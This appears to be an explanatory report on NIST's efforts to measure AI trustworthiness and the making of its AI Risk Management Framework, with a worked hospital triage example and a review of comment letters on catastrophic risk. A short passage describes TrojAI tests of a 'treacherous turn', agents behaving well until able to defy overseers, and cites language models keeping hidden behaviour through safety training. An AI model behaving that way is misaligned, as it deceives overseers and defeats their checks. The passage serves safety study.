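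An explanation can satisfy one of these two principles but not the other. A bank's software might tell a rejected applicant that "your income is too low", which anyone can understand, when the decision actually depended on hundreds of small factors. Researchers can test understanding by questioning users. Accuracy is harder to test because the tester needs to know how the system really reached its decision, and often nobody does. In 2021, NIST called its efforts to measure explainability "nascent". It planned a small test of explanation accuracy on its own AI systems, which help to set the certified values of its reference materials.

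NIST published its main guidance on bias, Special Publication 1270, in March 2022. When announcing it, NIST said that bias comes from human and systemic factors as well as from data and machine learning processes. Suppose a hospital uses software to decide which patients to see first. If the training data includes few elderly people, the software may misjudge them, which is a statistical or computational bias. A nurse who accepts the software's ranking even when a patient looks gravely ill shows a human bias. If poor patients have long found the hospital hard to reach, its records will understate how ill they are, which is a systemic bias. A test like the one NIST used for face recognition can detect the first problem but would usually miss the other two, because they lie in how people and institutions behave.

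### Why safety came last

Safety measurement was the least developed. In the 2021 plan, NIST described finished or planned evaluation work on accuracy, bias, security, privacy and explainability, but none on safety. It said only that it was "pursuing research" and considering formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check that a system meets a specification, as well as methods from healthcare and insurance. TREC's penalty for dangerous health advice was arguably the closest NIST came to a scored safety test, but NIST did not present it as one.

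One reason was that safety had no agreed meaning. Some people treat it as a single property, while others divide it into specification, robustness and assurance. Roughly, these mean whether the system has the right goal, whether it keeps to that goal in unfamiliar conditions, and whether people can check and control what it does.

Another difficulty, probably the greater one, is that safety testers have no answer key. TrojAI's evaluators knew which models were dangerous because they had made them so, but safety testers are often looking for harms that nobody planned or foresaw and that may be very rare. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in a million uses, a tester needs about three million trials that resemble real use, with no failures. New AI systems also lack the long records of past accidents that insurers can work from.

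TrojAI's evaluators looked for one kind of unplanned danger, the "treacherous turn". This is when an AI system behaves well until it is in a position to do otherwise, and then turns against its overseers' wishes. The evaluators trained AI agents in simple simulated worlds where such behaviour would earn a reward. Reese and colleagues report that no agent developed it unprompted, although the evaluators could easily train agents to do it on purpose. Because the worlds and agents were so simple, the absence of unprompted cases is weak evidence about more capable systems. It is more worrying that the behaviour was so easy to train deliberately, particularly as Reese and colleagues also cite research in which language models kept hidden behaviour of this kind through standard safety training.

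### Can fairness be measured like length?

Unlike length, fairness and safety have no single unit that applies to every system, so people who disagree about them can't settle the matter just by measuring more carefully. For example, a search engine's score for fair exposure can't be compared with a face recognition system's ratio of false matches to determine which system is fairer. How fair a face recognition system is can also depend on whether it is used to unlock a phone or search a database.

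People can also disagree about what fairness means, not only about how to measure it. Two people may know every error rate of a lending program and still disagree about whether it is fair, because one cares about equal approval rates and the other about equal treatment of people with the same income. On this view, an agency that publishes a "fairness score" takes a side in a moral argument while presenting the score as a technical result.

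The best reply is to claim less about what such measurements show. A car's crash rating measures only what happens to dummies in a few specified collisions, but buyers still learn something from it, and manufacturers can improve it. Likewise, a fiftyfold difference in false matches between two nationalities is clearly a problem for a border agency, even without a unit of fairness. NIST took this position in 2021 when it chose to concentrate on particular uses.

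This reply seems right, but it depends on people reading each number as narrowly as the testers intended. The misuse of the *Gender Shades* error rate shows that people often read such numbers too broadly. A perfect score in a TrojAI round would be just as easy to misread.

NIST staff have since tried to build context into the measurement itself. In *Branching Out*, Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025) propose "measurement trees", in which an overall score branches into narrower scores and, below those, individual answers from users and experts. A reader who doubts the overall score can trace it back through the tree. The paper draws on a wider argument among researchers that evaluators should borrow from social science, where researchers have long had to define abstract ideas carefully before trying to measure them.

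They tried the method on three applications built on language models, in a pilot with 51 people who tried to make the systems fail and 19 who used them more normally. Expert annotators labelled 196 sessions, including scripted tests. Scores ran from 0 to 10, and a higher score meant a greater risk that the system was not valid and reliable. A travel planner scored 2.88, a program that summarised television shows without giving away the plot scored 4.29, and a meal planner scored 6.30.

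On a scale where higher is worse, the meal planner scored 6.30 in the scripted tests, 3.39 when people tried to make it fail, and 2.80 in normal use. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have missed faults that the experts noticed, that the model may handle single scripted questions badly, or that the scripts may not have resembled real meal planning. The overall score is 6.30 because their method takes the worst of the three results. The average would have been about 4.2. They also note that the high scores came from small samples, and they advise against using the pilot to rank models because they had not yet worked out how uncertain the scores were.

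## How was the AI Risk Management Framework made, and what does it ask?

The National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021, gave NIST two years to write a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI. NIST released version 1.0 of the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) on 26 January 2023, 25 days late. The framework centres on a list of 72 things an organisation should do or have in place when it builds or uses AI, such as an inventory of its systems and a way to switch them off. The list contains no tests or pass marks, so each organisation has to find its own.

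### Eighteen months of drafting

NIST opened the work to the public on 29 July 2021 with a request for information in the Federal Register (2021), the US government's daily journal of official notices. NIST asked organisations how they managed AI risks, what they found hardest, and which existing standards it should take into account. It said the framework would be voluntary, readable by senior executives, and usable in any industry and under any country's laws. NIST planned to develop it in the same open way as its earlier Cybersecurity Framework and Privacy Framework.

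NIST gave people three weeks to reply, and later extended the deadline to 15 September. When NIST (2021) announced the request, Don Graves, the deputy commerce secretary, said the framework would improve American capabilities in "a very competitive global AI market". Elham Tabassi of NIST, who coordinated the work, said it might be impossible to eliminate AI's risks, and hoped that a collaborative process would lead many organisations to adopt the guidance.

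NIST held a first workshop on 19–21 October 2021 and published a concept paper on 13 December. It released the first full draft on 17 March 2022 and the second on 18 August, and held another workshop after each, according to NIST's *AI RMF Development* (2021). By NIST's count, the drafts drew about 400 sets of formal comments from more than 240 organisations.

The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, wanted NIST to match the framework to several international standards. The Bipartisan Policy Center had warned NIST about accuracy scores that treat all mistakes alike. When software looks for cancer in MRI scans, for example, a false positive can lead to needless procedures, and a false negative can leave a sick person believing they are well. Version 1.0 partly addresses this concern by recommending that both kinds of error be examined and noting that some failures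 do more harm than others.

### What changed between the drafts

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* (2021) already contained the framework's four "functions", or main groups of activities: Map, Measure, Manage and Govern. Roughly, an organisation maps the risks of an AI system, measures them and then manages them, while Govern covers the policies and people behind all three. NIST put Govern last to show that governance must continue for as long as a system is in use. NIST moved it to the front in the second draft, and version 1.0 advises most users to set up Govern first.

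The concept paper also proposed "implementation tiers" to help organisations judge whether their staff, tools and procedures were good enough for the risks they faced. NIST left the tiers out of the first draft and said it might add them later if people wanted them, but it never did. An organisation that follows version 1.0 therefore has no official scale for grading itself.

The list of trustworthiness characteristics changed most. In the first draft, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), there were 12 items in three classes:

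- Technical characteristics were accuracy, reliability, robustness and resilience. NIST thought that standard tests could measure these.
- Socio-technical characteristics were explainability, interpretability, privacy, safety and managing bias. NIST wrote that nobody could yet measure these automatically, and that people had to use judgment.
- Guiding principles were fairness, accountability and transparency.

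The second draft, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), replaced the three classes with a single list of seven characteristics, which version 1.0 kept with small changes. The new list is easier to remember, but it lost the first draft's clear and useful statement that a safety score and an accuracy score are different kinds of number. In version 1.0, NIST calls all seven characteristics socio-technical and recommends human judgment in choosing metrics and thresholds for any of them.

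NIST also widened its definition of AI. The first draft covered only algorithms that learn from data. Later versions cover any machine-based system that produces outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of objectives, which could include software that follows rules written by hand.

The number of subcategories, the individual items on NIST's list, grew from 44 in the first draft to 72 in version 1.0. Measure grew fastest, from seven to 22. NIST dropped one of the more demanding items, which appeared under Map in the first draft and called for a system's benefits to outweigh its risks, ideally in the judgment of an independent third party. In version 1.0, NIST instead asks organisations to examine benefits and costs and then decide whether to proceed.

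Chris McClean annotated both drafts for the consultancy Avanade, and version 1.0 includes some of the changes McClean requested, such as distinguishing security from resilience. McClean also thought that "privacy-enhanced" sounded like a marketing slogan, but NIST kept the term.

### Risk and trustworthiness in version 1.0

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how large its consequences would be. The consequences may be good or bad, and may affect individuals, groups, organisations, society or the environment.

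The definition does not specify how to combine the two parts. Suppose one system has a 1% chance of injuring 100 people, and another has a 50% chance of injuring two. Multiplying gives one expected injury for each, but many people would worry more about the first system. NIST leaves such choices to the organisation. It also declines to set a "risk tolerance", the amount of risk an organisation is ready to bear to achieve its aims. NIST says organisations should follow any limits already set by laws or industry rules, and define a reasonable tolerance themselves where there are none.

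NIST advises organisations to stop developing or using an AI system that presents unacceptable risks, such as one already causing severe harm, until those risks can be managed. This is the closest NIST comes to setting a fixed limit, and the organisation still has to judge when risks have become unacceptable.

The seven characteristics describe what a trustworthy system is like. Each has a matching subcategory under Measure:

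| Characteristic | What it means | What NIST asks the organisation to do |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | The system does its intended job and keeps doing it under given conditions | Demonstrate this, and document where the results may not apply (Measure 2.5) |
| Safe | Under defined conditions, it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment | Demonstrate this, and keep the remaining risk within the organisation's tolerance (2.6) |
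| Secure and resilient | It resists unauthorised access and copes with unexpected events | Evaluate and document (2.7) |
| Accountable and transparent | People can get information about the system, and someone answers for its results | Examine and document the risks (2.8) |
| Explainable and interpretable | People can learn how it works and what its outputs mean | Explain, validate and document the model, and interpret its outputs in context (2.9) |
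| Privacy-enhanced | It helps protect people's autonomy, identity and dignity | Examine and document the risk (2.10) |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Its developers and users address harmful bias and discrimination | Evaluate and document the results (2.11) |

According to the last column, an organisation should demonstrate that its system is valid and safe, but for fairness it only has to evaluate the system and record the results. On a literal reading, a company that tests its hiring software, finds that it is badly biased and files the results has met Measure 2.11, though it would then have to deal with the bias under Manage.

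NIST warns that the characteristics can conflict. For example, techniques that protect privacy can make a system less accurate when data are scarce, which can affect fairness. According to NIST, analysis can show whether a conflict exists and how large it is, but choosing between the characteristics depends on values. NIST asks only that organisations choose openly and be able to justify their choice.

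### The four functions

Each function has several categories, which contain the 72 subcategories:

| Function | Purpose | Categories | Subcategories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Put people, policies and a culture of risk management in place | Policies and procedures; accountability and training; workforce diversity and inclusion; a culture of considering and communicating risk; engagement with people outside the team; third-party software and data | 19 |
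| Map | Understand what the system is for and what could go wrong | Context; type of system; capabilities, benefits and costs; risks from components; impacts on people and society | 18 |
| Measure | Analyse and track the risks | Methods and metrics; evaluation of the trustworthiness characteristics; tracking risks over time; feedback on whether the measurements work | 22 |
| Manage | Decide what to do about the risks and do it | Prioritising and responding; increasing benefits and reducing harm; third-party risks; plans for response, recovery and communication | 13 |

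NIST says the framework is not a checklist. A small company may pick a few categories, while a large one may apply them all. Once Govern is in place, they can work through the other functions in almost any order. NIST expects organisations to repeat the process as the system and its surroundings change.

### What Measure asks, and what it leaves out

Measure is the part closest to NIST's traditional work. In its first category, NIST asks organisations to choose metrics for the risks they found under Map, starting with the most significant, and to record any risks they will not or cannot measure. They should also involve people who did not build the system. These can be independent assessors or internal experts, so a company can follow the framework without letting any outsider test its product.

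The second category has 13 subcategories. Seven of them correspond to the characteristics in the table above. The others are about the quality of the testing:

- The organisation documents its test data, metrics and tools.
- When it runs tests on people, it meets the rules that protect them and chooses participants who represent the relevant population.
- It measures performance in conditions similar to those of real use.
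- It monitors the system once people are using it.
- It assesses the environmental impact of training and running the model.
- It evaluates whether its own metrics and testing procedures work.

The item on realistic conditions deals with a weakness of NIST's face recognition tests, which used good photographs from government files. The last item is unusual because it calls for organisations to check how well their tests work. A hospital might find, for example, that a high score on old records is weak evidence of how well its software performs on a busy night.

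The third category covers risks that appear or grow later. Organisations should look for ways to track risks even when no metric exists, and should give users and affected communities a way to report problems and appeal against a system's decisions. Under the fourth, organisations should consult experts and users about whether the measurements reflect what happens in practice.

The framework's advice is sensible, but it does not include a test that an engineer could run. NIST does not name a dataset, require a particular metric, or specify how many cases to test or what error rate is too high. The only comparison with a limit is in Measure 2.6, on safety, and that limit is the organisation's own risk tolerance.

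Unlike the Face Recognition Vendor Test, the framework's Measure function lets an organisation choose the test, score itself and decide whether to share the result. Two companies could therefore follow the framework and produce scores that can't be compared.

NIST had good reason to stop there, since it acknowledged in version 1.0 that experts had not agreed on robust ways to measure risk and trustworthiness, and that people can oversimplify or game existing measures. NIST has continued to build narrower tests separately. In July 2026 it unveiled the AI Technology Evaluation, which will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

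### A hospital works through the framework

Suppose a hospital wants to buy software that reads the notes on each patient arriving in its emergency department and marks the patient as urgent or able to wait.

NIST's advice under Govern is fairly definite. The hospital's senior leaders should take responsibility for decisions about the software's risks. The hospital should know which laws apply, train its staff, add the software to an inventory and plan how to retire it safely. Because an outside company makes the software, the hospital also needs a plan in case the software fails. NIST does not say how much risk the hospital should accept, which is the hardest decision at this stage.

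Under Map, the hospital writes down what the software is for, who will use it, what it cannot do and how nurses will oversee it. It also estimates how likely each kind of mistake is and how much harm it would do. The framework may help most here, because it could prompt someone to ask whether the software works for patients who speak little English before the hospital has paid for it. NIST tells the hospital to set and document its risk tolerance, but again gives no figure.

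Under Measure, the hospital tries the software on the records of 2,000 past patients, 200 of whom turned out to need urgent care. The supplier offers two settings:

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent patients it misses | 10 of 200 (5%) | 4 of 200 (2%) |
| Other patients it wrongly marks as urgent | 360 of 1,800 (20%) | 720 of 1,800 (40%) |
| Patients it classifies correctly | 81.5% | 63.8% |

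Setting A is more accurate overall, but setting B misses fewer people who are seriously ill. Setting B also puts 360 more patients who could wait into the urgent queue, where they may delay patients who can't wait. NIST tells the hospital to measure and document performance and to pay attention to which errors do more harm, but not which setting to choose or whether missing 2% is acceptable. NIST also points out that software that replaces or assists people needs a human baseline. If the nurses miss 6% of urgent patients without the software, both settings look better than they would if the nurses missed 1%.

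The hospital must also evaluate fairness. Suppose 40 of the 200 urgent patients were over 80, and setting A missed four of them (10%) and six of the other 160 (just under 4%). With so few patients, the difference could be due to chance. If the true miss rate for people over 80 were 5%, a sample of 40 would still include four or more misses about one time in seven. A careful hospital would test more records. The framework sets no minimum number of records, so a careless hospital could report either that it had found a problem or that it had found no statistically significant difference, and both reports would count as documentation.

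Under Manage, the hospital decides whether to go ahead. It can mitigate the risk, for example by having a nurse check everyone over 80. It can also transfer the risk, avoid it by not buying the software, or accept it. NIST tells the hospital to consider alternatives that do not use AI, such as hiring another nurse. If the hospital does buy the software, someone must be responsible for switching it off when it performs badly, and the hospital should tell affected people about errors. NIST does not say how many missed patients should lead to a shutdown.

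By the end, the hospital would probably have caught several problems it might otherwise have missed. It would also have made every difficult judgment itself. Another hospital considering the same software, with the same results, could reasonably have decided not to buy it.

### The Playbook, Roadmap, crosswalks and profiles

NIST put much of the practical advice into separate documents so that it could update them more often. One of these, the Playbook, is a voluntary online guide that suggests actions and references for the framework's subcategories, and people can propose additions. In August 2022, NIST published a draft Playbook alongside the second draft of the framework, but it covered only the Govern and Map functions. A spokesperson told FedScoop (2022) that NIST was still working on the other two, Measure and Manage. NIST released the first complete Playbook on 30 March 2023, two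 months after version 1.0 of the framework.

The Roadmap lists research and further guidance that NIST considers priorities, and others can contribute to it. Crosswalks are tables that match parts of the framework to parts of other documents. A company that already follows an international standard on AI risk can use a crosswalk to see which of NIST's subcategories it has covered and avoid repeating that work. The framework's first draft included an early crosswalk, a chart comparing NIST's terms with those of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the European Union's AI Act and a US executive order.

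Profiles adapt the framework to particular circumstances. NIST describes three kinds:

- A use-case profile covers one application, such as hiring or fair housing.
- A temporal profile describes how an organisation manages AI risk now, or how it wants to. Comparing the two shows what it still has to do.
- A cross-sectoral profile covers something that many industries share, such as the use of large language models.

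NIST does not prescribe a template for profiles, and other bodies can write their own. The State Department published one on AI and human rights for governments, companies and civil society groups (NIST, 2025). A profile could in principle supply the missing thresholds. For example, a group of hospitals could agree on how many urgent patients triage software may miss and put that number in a shared profile.

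### Who uses it, and does it work?

The framework's users are hard to count because organisations do not have to register and there is no official certificate. An organisation may also apply only some parts of the framework, so two companies that say they use the AI RMF may be doing very different things. NIST's online resource centre collects examples of organisations that use it, but these do not show how common or thorough the use is.

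References in law are easier to find. Before NIST had finished, the law firm Faegre Drinker predicted in *NIST Releases New Draft of Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework for Comment* (2022) that the framework could influence legislation. The firm noted that earlier NIST frameworks had served as a basis for state and federal rules, such as New York's 2017 cybersecurity regulation for financial companies.

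Colorado's 2024 AI law required organisations that used "high-risk" AI to have a risk management program, and named NIST's framework as one of the standards for judging whether the program was reasonable. Following the framework could also help a company defend itself if it found and fixed a violation. Legislators replaced the law in 2026. A 2025 Texas law offers a similar defence to companies that discover a violation through their own review and otherwise substantially comply with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework.

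Such laws give companies a strong reason to adopt the framework, which NIST could not do by itself. They also change what the framework is for. NIST wrote in its first draft that nobody should use the document to certify an AI system, and in its second that it was "not a compliance mechanism". A judge who has to decide whether a company "substantially complies" with the framework must treat it as something close to a compliance mechanism. That is difficult because many of the subcategories have no clear point at which an organisation has met them.

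Regulators can also write their own guidance. In 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, gave its examiners a framework for evaluating how banks use AI. OCC (2026) covers many of the same subjects as NIST's framework, including accountability, testing and outside suppliers, and gives illustrative definitions of risk tiers. Banks have more reason to take it seriously than NIST's, because examiners will ask them about it.

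None of this shows whether organisations that use NIST's framework manage risk better. In version 1.0, NIST said it would later work with others on ways to measure the framework's effectiveness. It listed nine benefits that users could expect, such as better processes, greater awareness and a stronger organisational culture. All nine concern how organisations work rather than reductions in accidents or other harm.

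A convincing study would have to measure harm directly. Researchers could compare how many urgent patients triage software misses at hospitals that use the framework and at similar hospitals that do not. They would still need to account for the likelihood that careful hospitals are more inclined to adopt it. A survey in which companies report that the framework improved their risk management would be much weaker evidence, because the people who answer are often the people who chose it.

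### Compliance on paper

Critics of voluntary process frameworks argue that a company can follow every step and still release a dangerous product. The text of version 1.0 gives this argument some support, since just over half of the 72 subcategories call for documentation, including 15 of the 22 under Measure. A company could hire a consultant to produce all the documents without changing its software.

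McClean raised a related problem in comments on the first draft. NIST wanted companies to manage AI risks together with their other business risks, but companies' risk management programs usually focus on threats to the company. McClean suggested that if managers rank the risk of a lawsuit alongside the risk of harm to strangers, they will probably spend their money on protecting the company. NIST kept its advice to manage the risks together in version 1.0. The framework also asks organisations to consider harm to people who never use the system, but it cannot make them give that harm much weight.

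NIST conceded part of the argument, writing that using the framework alone would not create the right incentives and that effective risk management depends on commitment from senior leaders.

Supporters can reply that documents matter when outsiders read them. If the hospital records that its software misses 10% of urgent patients over 80 and then does nothing, a patient's lawyer has a much easier case. A buyer can ask to see a supplier's test results, and a regulator can compare what a company wrote with what it did. Without these records, a company could more easily claim it had not known about a problem. They can also say that a stricter voluntary framework would have attracted fewer users.

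The reply is persuasive when someone outside the company with some power, such as an examiner or a large customer, reads the documents. It is much weaker when the documents stay inside the company, and NIST does not ask organisations to publish them. The framework is probably most helpful to organisations that already want to be careful but do not know where to start.

### Revisions since 2023

On 26 July 2024, NIST published the Generative AI Profile, which applies the framework to systems that produce text, images and other content. It describes 12 risks, including "confabulation", in which a system confidently states something false, and suggests actions to manage them. On 7 April 2026, NIST released a concept note for another profile, on AI in critical infrastructure, according to its web page *AI Risk Management Framework*.

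NIST has also started to write more specific voluntary guidance outside the framework. In version 1.0 of the framework, NIST had asked organisations in general terms to be able to deactivate a system and to communicate about incidents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten practices for companies whose AI agents act without authorisation during training or testing, including checking that the monitoring works, strengthening containment before restarting an agent, and notifying the government. NIST's former AI Safety Institute, which by October 2026 had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, worked on the document with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

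NIST had planned to formally review the framework by 2028, but the White House asked for changes sooner. In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, it told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, according to NIST's online copy of the framework. In 2026 NIST still offered version 1.0, with a notice that it was revising the document. By the end of September 2026, NIST had renamed its main AI web page "Super intelligence", but it still listed the framework there under the same name as before.

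The order affects some parts of version 1.0 much more than others. Govern 3 is explicitly about workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. Measure 2.12 covers environmental impact but does not use the term "climate change". Misinformation is more relevant to the Generative AI Profile, which lists "information integrity" as one of its 12 risks.

Deleting these passages could also remove advice that has little to do with the political dispute. In one of Govern 3's two subcategories, NIST advises organisations to define who oversees an AI system and how to divide the work between people and the system. If NIST deletes all of Govern 3, it will need to move that advice elsewhere. Measure 2.11, on fairness and bias, does not mention diversity or inclusion, so NIST could follow the order and still ask the hospital to check whether its software misses more of its older patients.

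## Did the framework deal with catastrophic risks and general-purpose models?

NIST dealt with catastrophic risks and general-purpose models only briefly in version 1.0 of the framework. It advised organisations to stop work on an AI system when catastrophic risks are present, and it warned that the failures of large general-purpose models are hard to predict. It did not explain how to recognise a catastrophic risk, or how a developer should assess a model that thousands of customers will use in different ways. AI safety researchers had been raising both problems since 2021 in letters that NIST published.

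### What safety researchers asked for

A group at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote to NIST at all four stages of drafting, from the request for information to the second draft. In their first letter, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2021), Barrett, Gilbert and colleagues asked NIST to cover global catastrophic risks, such as events that kill millions of people or cost trillions of dollars. They argued that companies tend to overlook these risks because each one looks unlikely or seems to be someone else's responsibility, and because there is little guidance on assessing them. They wanted NIST to include such risks from the first version, since decisions companies were making then could affect dangers that appear much later.

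The group was also concerned about models whose uses nobody knows in advance. Risk assessors often begin with a product's intended use. But OpenAI's GPT-3 could already match specialised programs at some tasks, so a list of intended uses would leave out much of what customers or criminals might do with it. The group proposed an "assessment of generality", a quick check of how many kinds of work a system can do. A program that sorts screws would need little further assessment. A very general model would get a deeper assessment that looked further ahead and continued over time. This is a sensible way to use limited effort, though agreeing on how to measure generality would be difficult.

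Englander and Wang (2021), who answered the same request for information with two colleagues, wanted NIST itself to approach AI safety researchers. They named Anthropic, founded that year, among the organisations to contact. They complained that decision makers often dismissed the risks of very advanced AI as "science fiction" without examining the arguments. One argument is that a capable system may achieve the goal its designers wrote down in a way they never wanted, and that they may find out too late to prevent it. They also worried that companies or countries racing each other would have a reason to cut corners on safety. They thought the solution might include treaties, which are far beyond NIST's powers.

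NIST seemed to have listened. In its December 2021 concept paper, it wrote that organisations should consider the combined risk from unlikely but very damaging events. It also mentioned the need for "alignment" of ever more powerful systems, which roughly means making them do what people intend. Small risks can add up to a large one. Suppose a model could cause a disaster in 50 independent ways, each with a one-in-1,000 chance per year. A manager might dismiss each of them, but the chance of at least one disaster in a year is almost 5%.

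NIST left this passage out of its first draft in March 2022. In *Response to NIST AI RMF Initial Draft*, Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) asked NIST to restore it. They wrote that large models can have unexpected capabilities, and therefore unexpected risks, and that products in many industries may depend on the same model. They also objected to NIST's statement that the framework would respond to new risks as they emerged, because people can learn from small mistakes that way but not from an irreversible catastrophe.

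A day later, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in Oxford, made the same request. In *Comments on the Initial Draft of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework*, Schuett and Anderljung (2022) also wanted NIST to address misuse separately, such as someone using drug-discovery software to look for new poisons. They feared that companies would deal with unlikely disasters in a "box-ticking fashion", and asked NIST to recommend internal audits to prevent this. They suggested updating the framework about every two years, and NIST promised in version 1.0 to formally review it within five years.

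OpenAI's one request, in *Comments on the March 17, 2022 Initial Draft of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), was that NIST make alignment with human values and intentions a guiding principle. It argued that alignment failures could do more harm as systems became more powerful, and that a mention from NIST would encourage research. The principle would have required little of OpenAI, since the company was already working on alignment and the proposal included no test for meeting it. Schuett and Anderljung wanted the same principle, but added that companies would find it easier to align systems with their users' intentions than with human values in general.

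These letters were a small part of what NIST received. NIST's *Comments on the 1st Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) lists about 90 submissions, many from companies and trade groups. The list includes OpenAI, Google and Microsoft but not Anthropic. The safety letters may not have been fully independent of one another. Berkeley's Anthony Barrett offered to discuss comments with anyone in AI safety who was preparing them, in a post on an online forum popular with people who worry about catastrophic risks. An anonymous commenter made a similar case about unlikely disasters, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *NIST's Artificial Intelligence Framework Should Address Low-Probability, High-Impact Risks* (2022).

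### What business groups asked for

The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI, 2022), which represents large technology companies, wanted NIST to state that a system does not pose a "high or infinite risk" just because nobody can measure its risk, and that missing data should not justify halting a technology. It also wanted companies to choose which of their systems the framework would cover, arguing that AI was so common that covering every system would be a burden.

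ITI argued in its comments on the second draft that NIST overestimated developers' control over general-purpose models, because the company that deploys such a model largely decides what it is for. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce went further in *C TEC RFI RMF Initial Draft* (2022), arguing that a user who turns a general-purpose tool into a system for high-risk work should have to meet the requirements for high-risk systems. The Chamber also asked NIST to keep the framework flexible and avoid policy judgments.

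ITI and the Berkeley group did agree on some points. ITI wanted companies to consider how people might use a system inappropriately or outside its intended purpose, which was close to what the Berkeley group wanted. Both groups disliked the first draft's split between technical and socio-technical characteristics, which NIST later dropped.

The main disagreement was over who should look for the dangers of a general-purpose model. The business groups were right that a developer cannot foresee every use. For example, only a hospital knows its patients and how its nurses work. But some faults are in the model itself, however it is used. If a model will explain how to make a nerve agent, a company that rents access to it may never find out, and usually cannot retrain it. The developer is much better placed to find such a fault before release.

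ITI and the Berkeley group also disagreed about what to do without evidence. ITI's rule is reasonable for ordinary products, which a company can release, watch for problems and fix. It works badly for the irreversible events that worried the Berkeley group, because the first convincing evidence might come from the catastrophe itself.

### What NIST accepted

The UC Berkeley group's last letter, *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022), contained many suggested edits, so it is the easiest to compare with the final text. The table compares some of its main requests with version 1.0.

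| Request | Who made it | What NIST did in version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the concept paper's passage on catastrophic risk and alignment | Barrett and colleagues; Schuett and Anderljung | Did not restore it, but noted that AI risks can be long-term, low-probability, systemic or high-impact |
| Make alignment a guiding principle | OpenAI; Schuett and Anderljung | Did not add it to the trustworthiness characteristics |
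| Mention abuse and misuse in the passage on security | UC Berkeley | Added both words |
| Make clear that safety testing comes before release | UC Berkeley | Changed "deployed product" to a system "to be deployed" |
| Include other beneficial uses, and misuses, when describing what a system is for | UC Berkeley | Added beneficial uses to Map 1.1, but not misuses |
| Plan a response to every identified risk, not only the most significant | UC Berkeley | Asked for responses to "high priority" risks |
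| State that an unmeasured risk is not necessarily a high one | ITI | Wrote that it is not necessarily high or low |
| Compare AI with the people it replaces or assists | ITI | Added a passage on human baselines |
| Make users responsible when they turn general-purpose tools to high-risk work | U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Wrote that everyone involved shares responsibility |

The evidence that a letter caused a change is strongest where NIST used the commenter's own words. For instance, Berkeley proposed a new opening for a sentence on tracking emergent risks, and NIST adopted it almost exactly. Similar wording does not prove that a letter caused a change, because NIST had hundreds of comments to consider and others may have asked for the same thing.

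NIST accepted many small corrections from the safety researchers but few of their larger ideas. It never adopted the assessment of generality, and it asked for nothing special from the developers of the most capable models. It did add an appendix on how AI differs from ordinary software, which mentions the difficulty of predicting how large pre-trained models will fail. UC Berkeley praised this in the second draft. But the appendix describes the problem without giving developers any way to address it.

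NIST improved ITI's sentence by adding "or low". ITI wanted to guard against the assumption that unknown risks are large, and NIST's addition also ruled out the assumption that a risk nobody has measured is probably small. The revised sentence still includes no advice on whether a company should go ahead while it doesn't know how large a risk is.

### When should development stop?

In the first draft, NIST asked managers to consider whether an AI system should be built or used at all. Barrett and colleagues asked NIST to expand on this and encourage companies to avoid systems with unacceptable risks. In the second draft, NIST added a much stronger passage. It said that if negative impacts were imminent, severe harms were already occurring, or catastrophic risks were present, "development and deployment should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation had sufficiently mitigated the risks.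 UC Berkeley urged NIST to keep the passage, and it did.

NIST changed some of the wording, however. The second draft referred to "some cases" in which a system presents "the highest risk", while Version 1.0 covers all cases of "unacceptable" risk and gives the three situations as examples. NIST also replaced "mitigated" with "managed", which is arguably weaker, since a company can manage a risk by accepting it.

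The passage is unusual because it covers development as well as release. A company that followed it might have to stop training a model that no customer had used. This matters if a model could be dangerous before release, for example because someone could steal it.

But NIST did not define "catastrophic" or explain when a risk counts as "present". Suppose a company's testers think there is a 1% chance that a new model would help someone start a deadly epidemic. One manager could say that a catastrophic risk is present and training must stop. Another could say that 1% is a guess, that no harm is imminent, and that the company finds the risk acceptable. Both positions are consistent with NIST's text, and a company that wants to sell the model has a financial reason to prefer the second.

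The passage is also in the framework's introductory part, outside the list of 72 subcategories. A company working through the list would reach Manage 1.1, which calls for deciding whether development or deployment should proceed but does not mention catastrophic risks.

NIST cannot enforce the passage, so it is probably most useful as something others can cite. An employee who wants to halt a project can point to a government document that says careful organisations do this, and so can a lawyer after an accident. This can help, but only if someone knows about the risk and is willing to speak up.

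### GPT-4 as a test case

OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model, in March 2023, less than two months after version 1.0 of the framework came out. The Federation of American Scientists' *How Do OpenAI's Efforts To Make GPT-4 "Safer" Stack Up* used the framework to examine the company's safety work, and noted that leading AI companies could mostly decide for themselves whether a model was safe enough to release. Parts of the framework fit a model like GPT-4 badly.

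Under the framework's Map function, a hospital buying software to sort emergency patients can describe in a page what the software is for, who will use it and where. OpenAI's first business customers for GPT-4 included a language-learning app, a bank and a service for blind people, and millions of others could ask the model for almost anything. OpenAI could list the uses it had thought of and forbid some others, but it could not describe every setting because its customers were still coming up with new uses.

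The framework's Measure function is even harder to apply to general-purpose models. NIST asks for tests in conditions similar to those of real use, but people used GPT-4 in thousands of different conditions, and no single answer key could cover them all.

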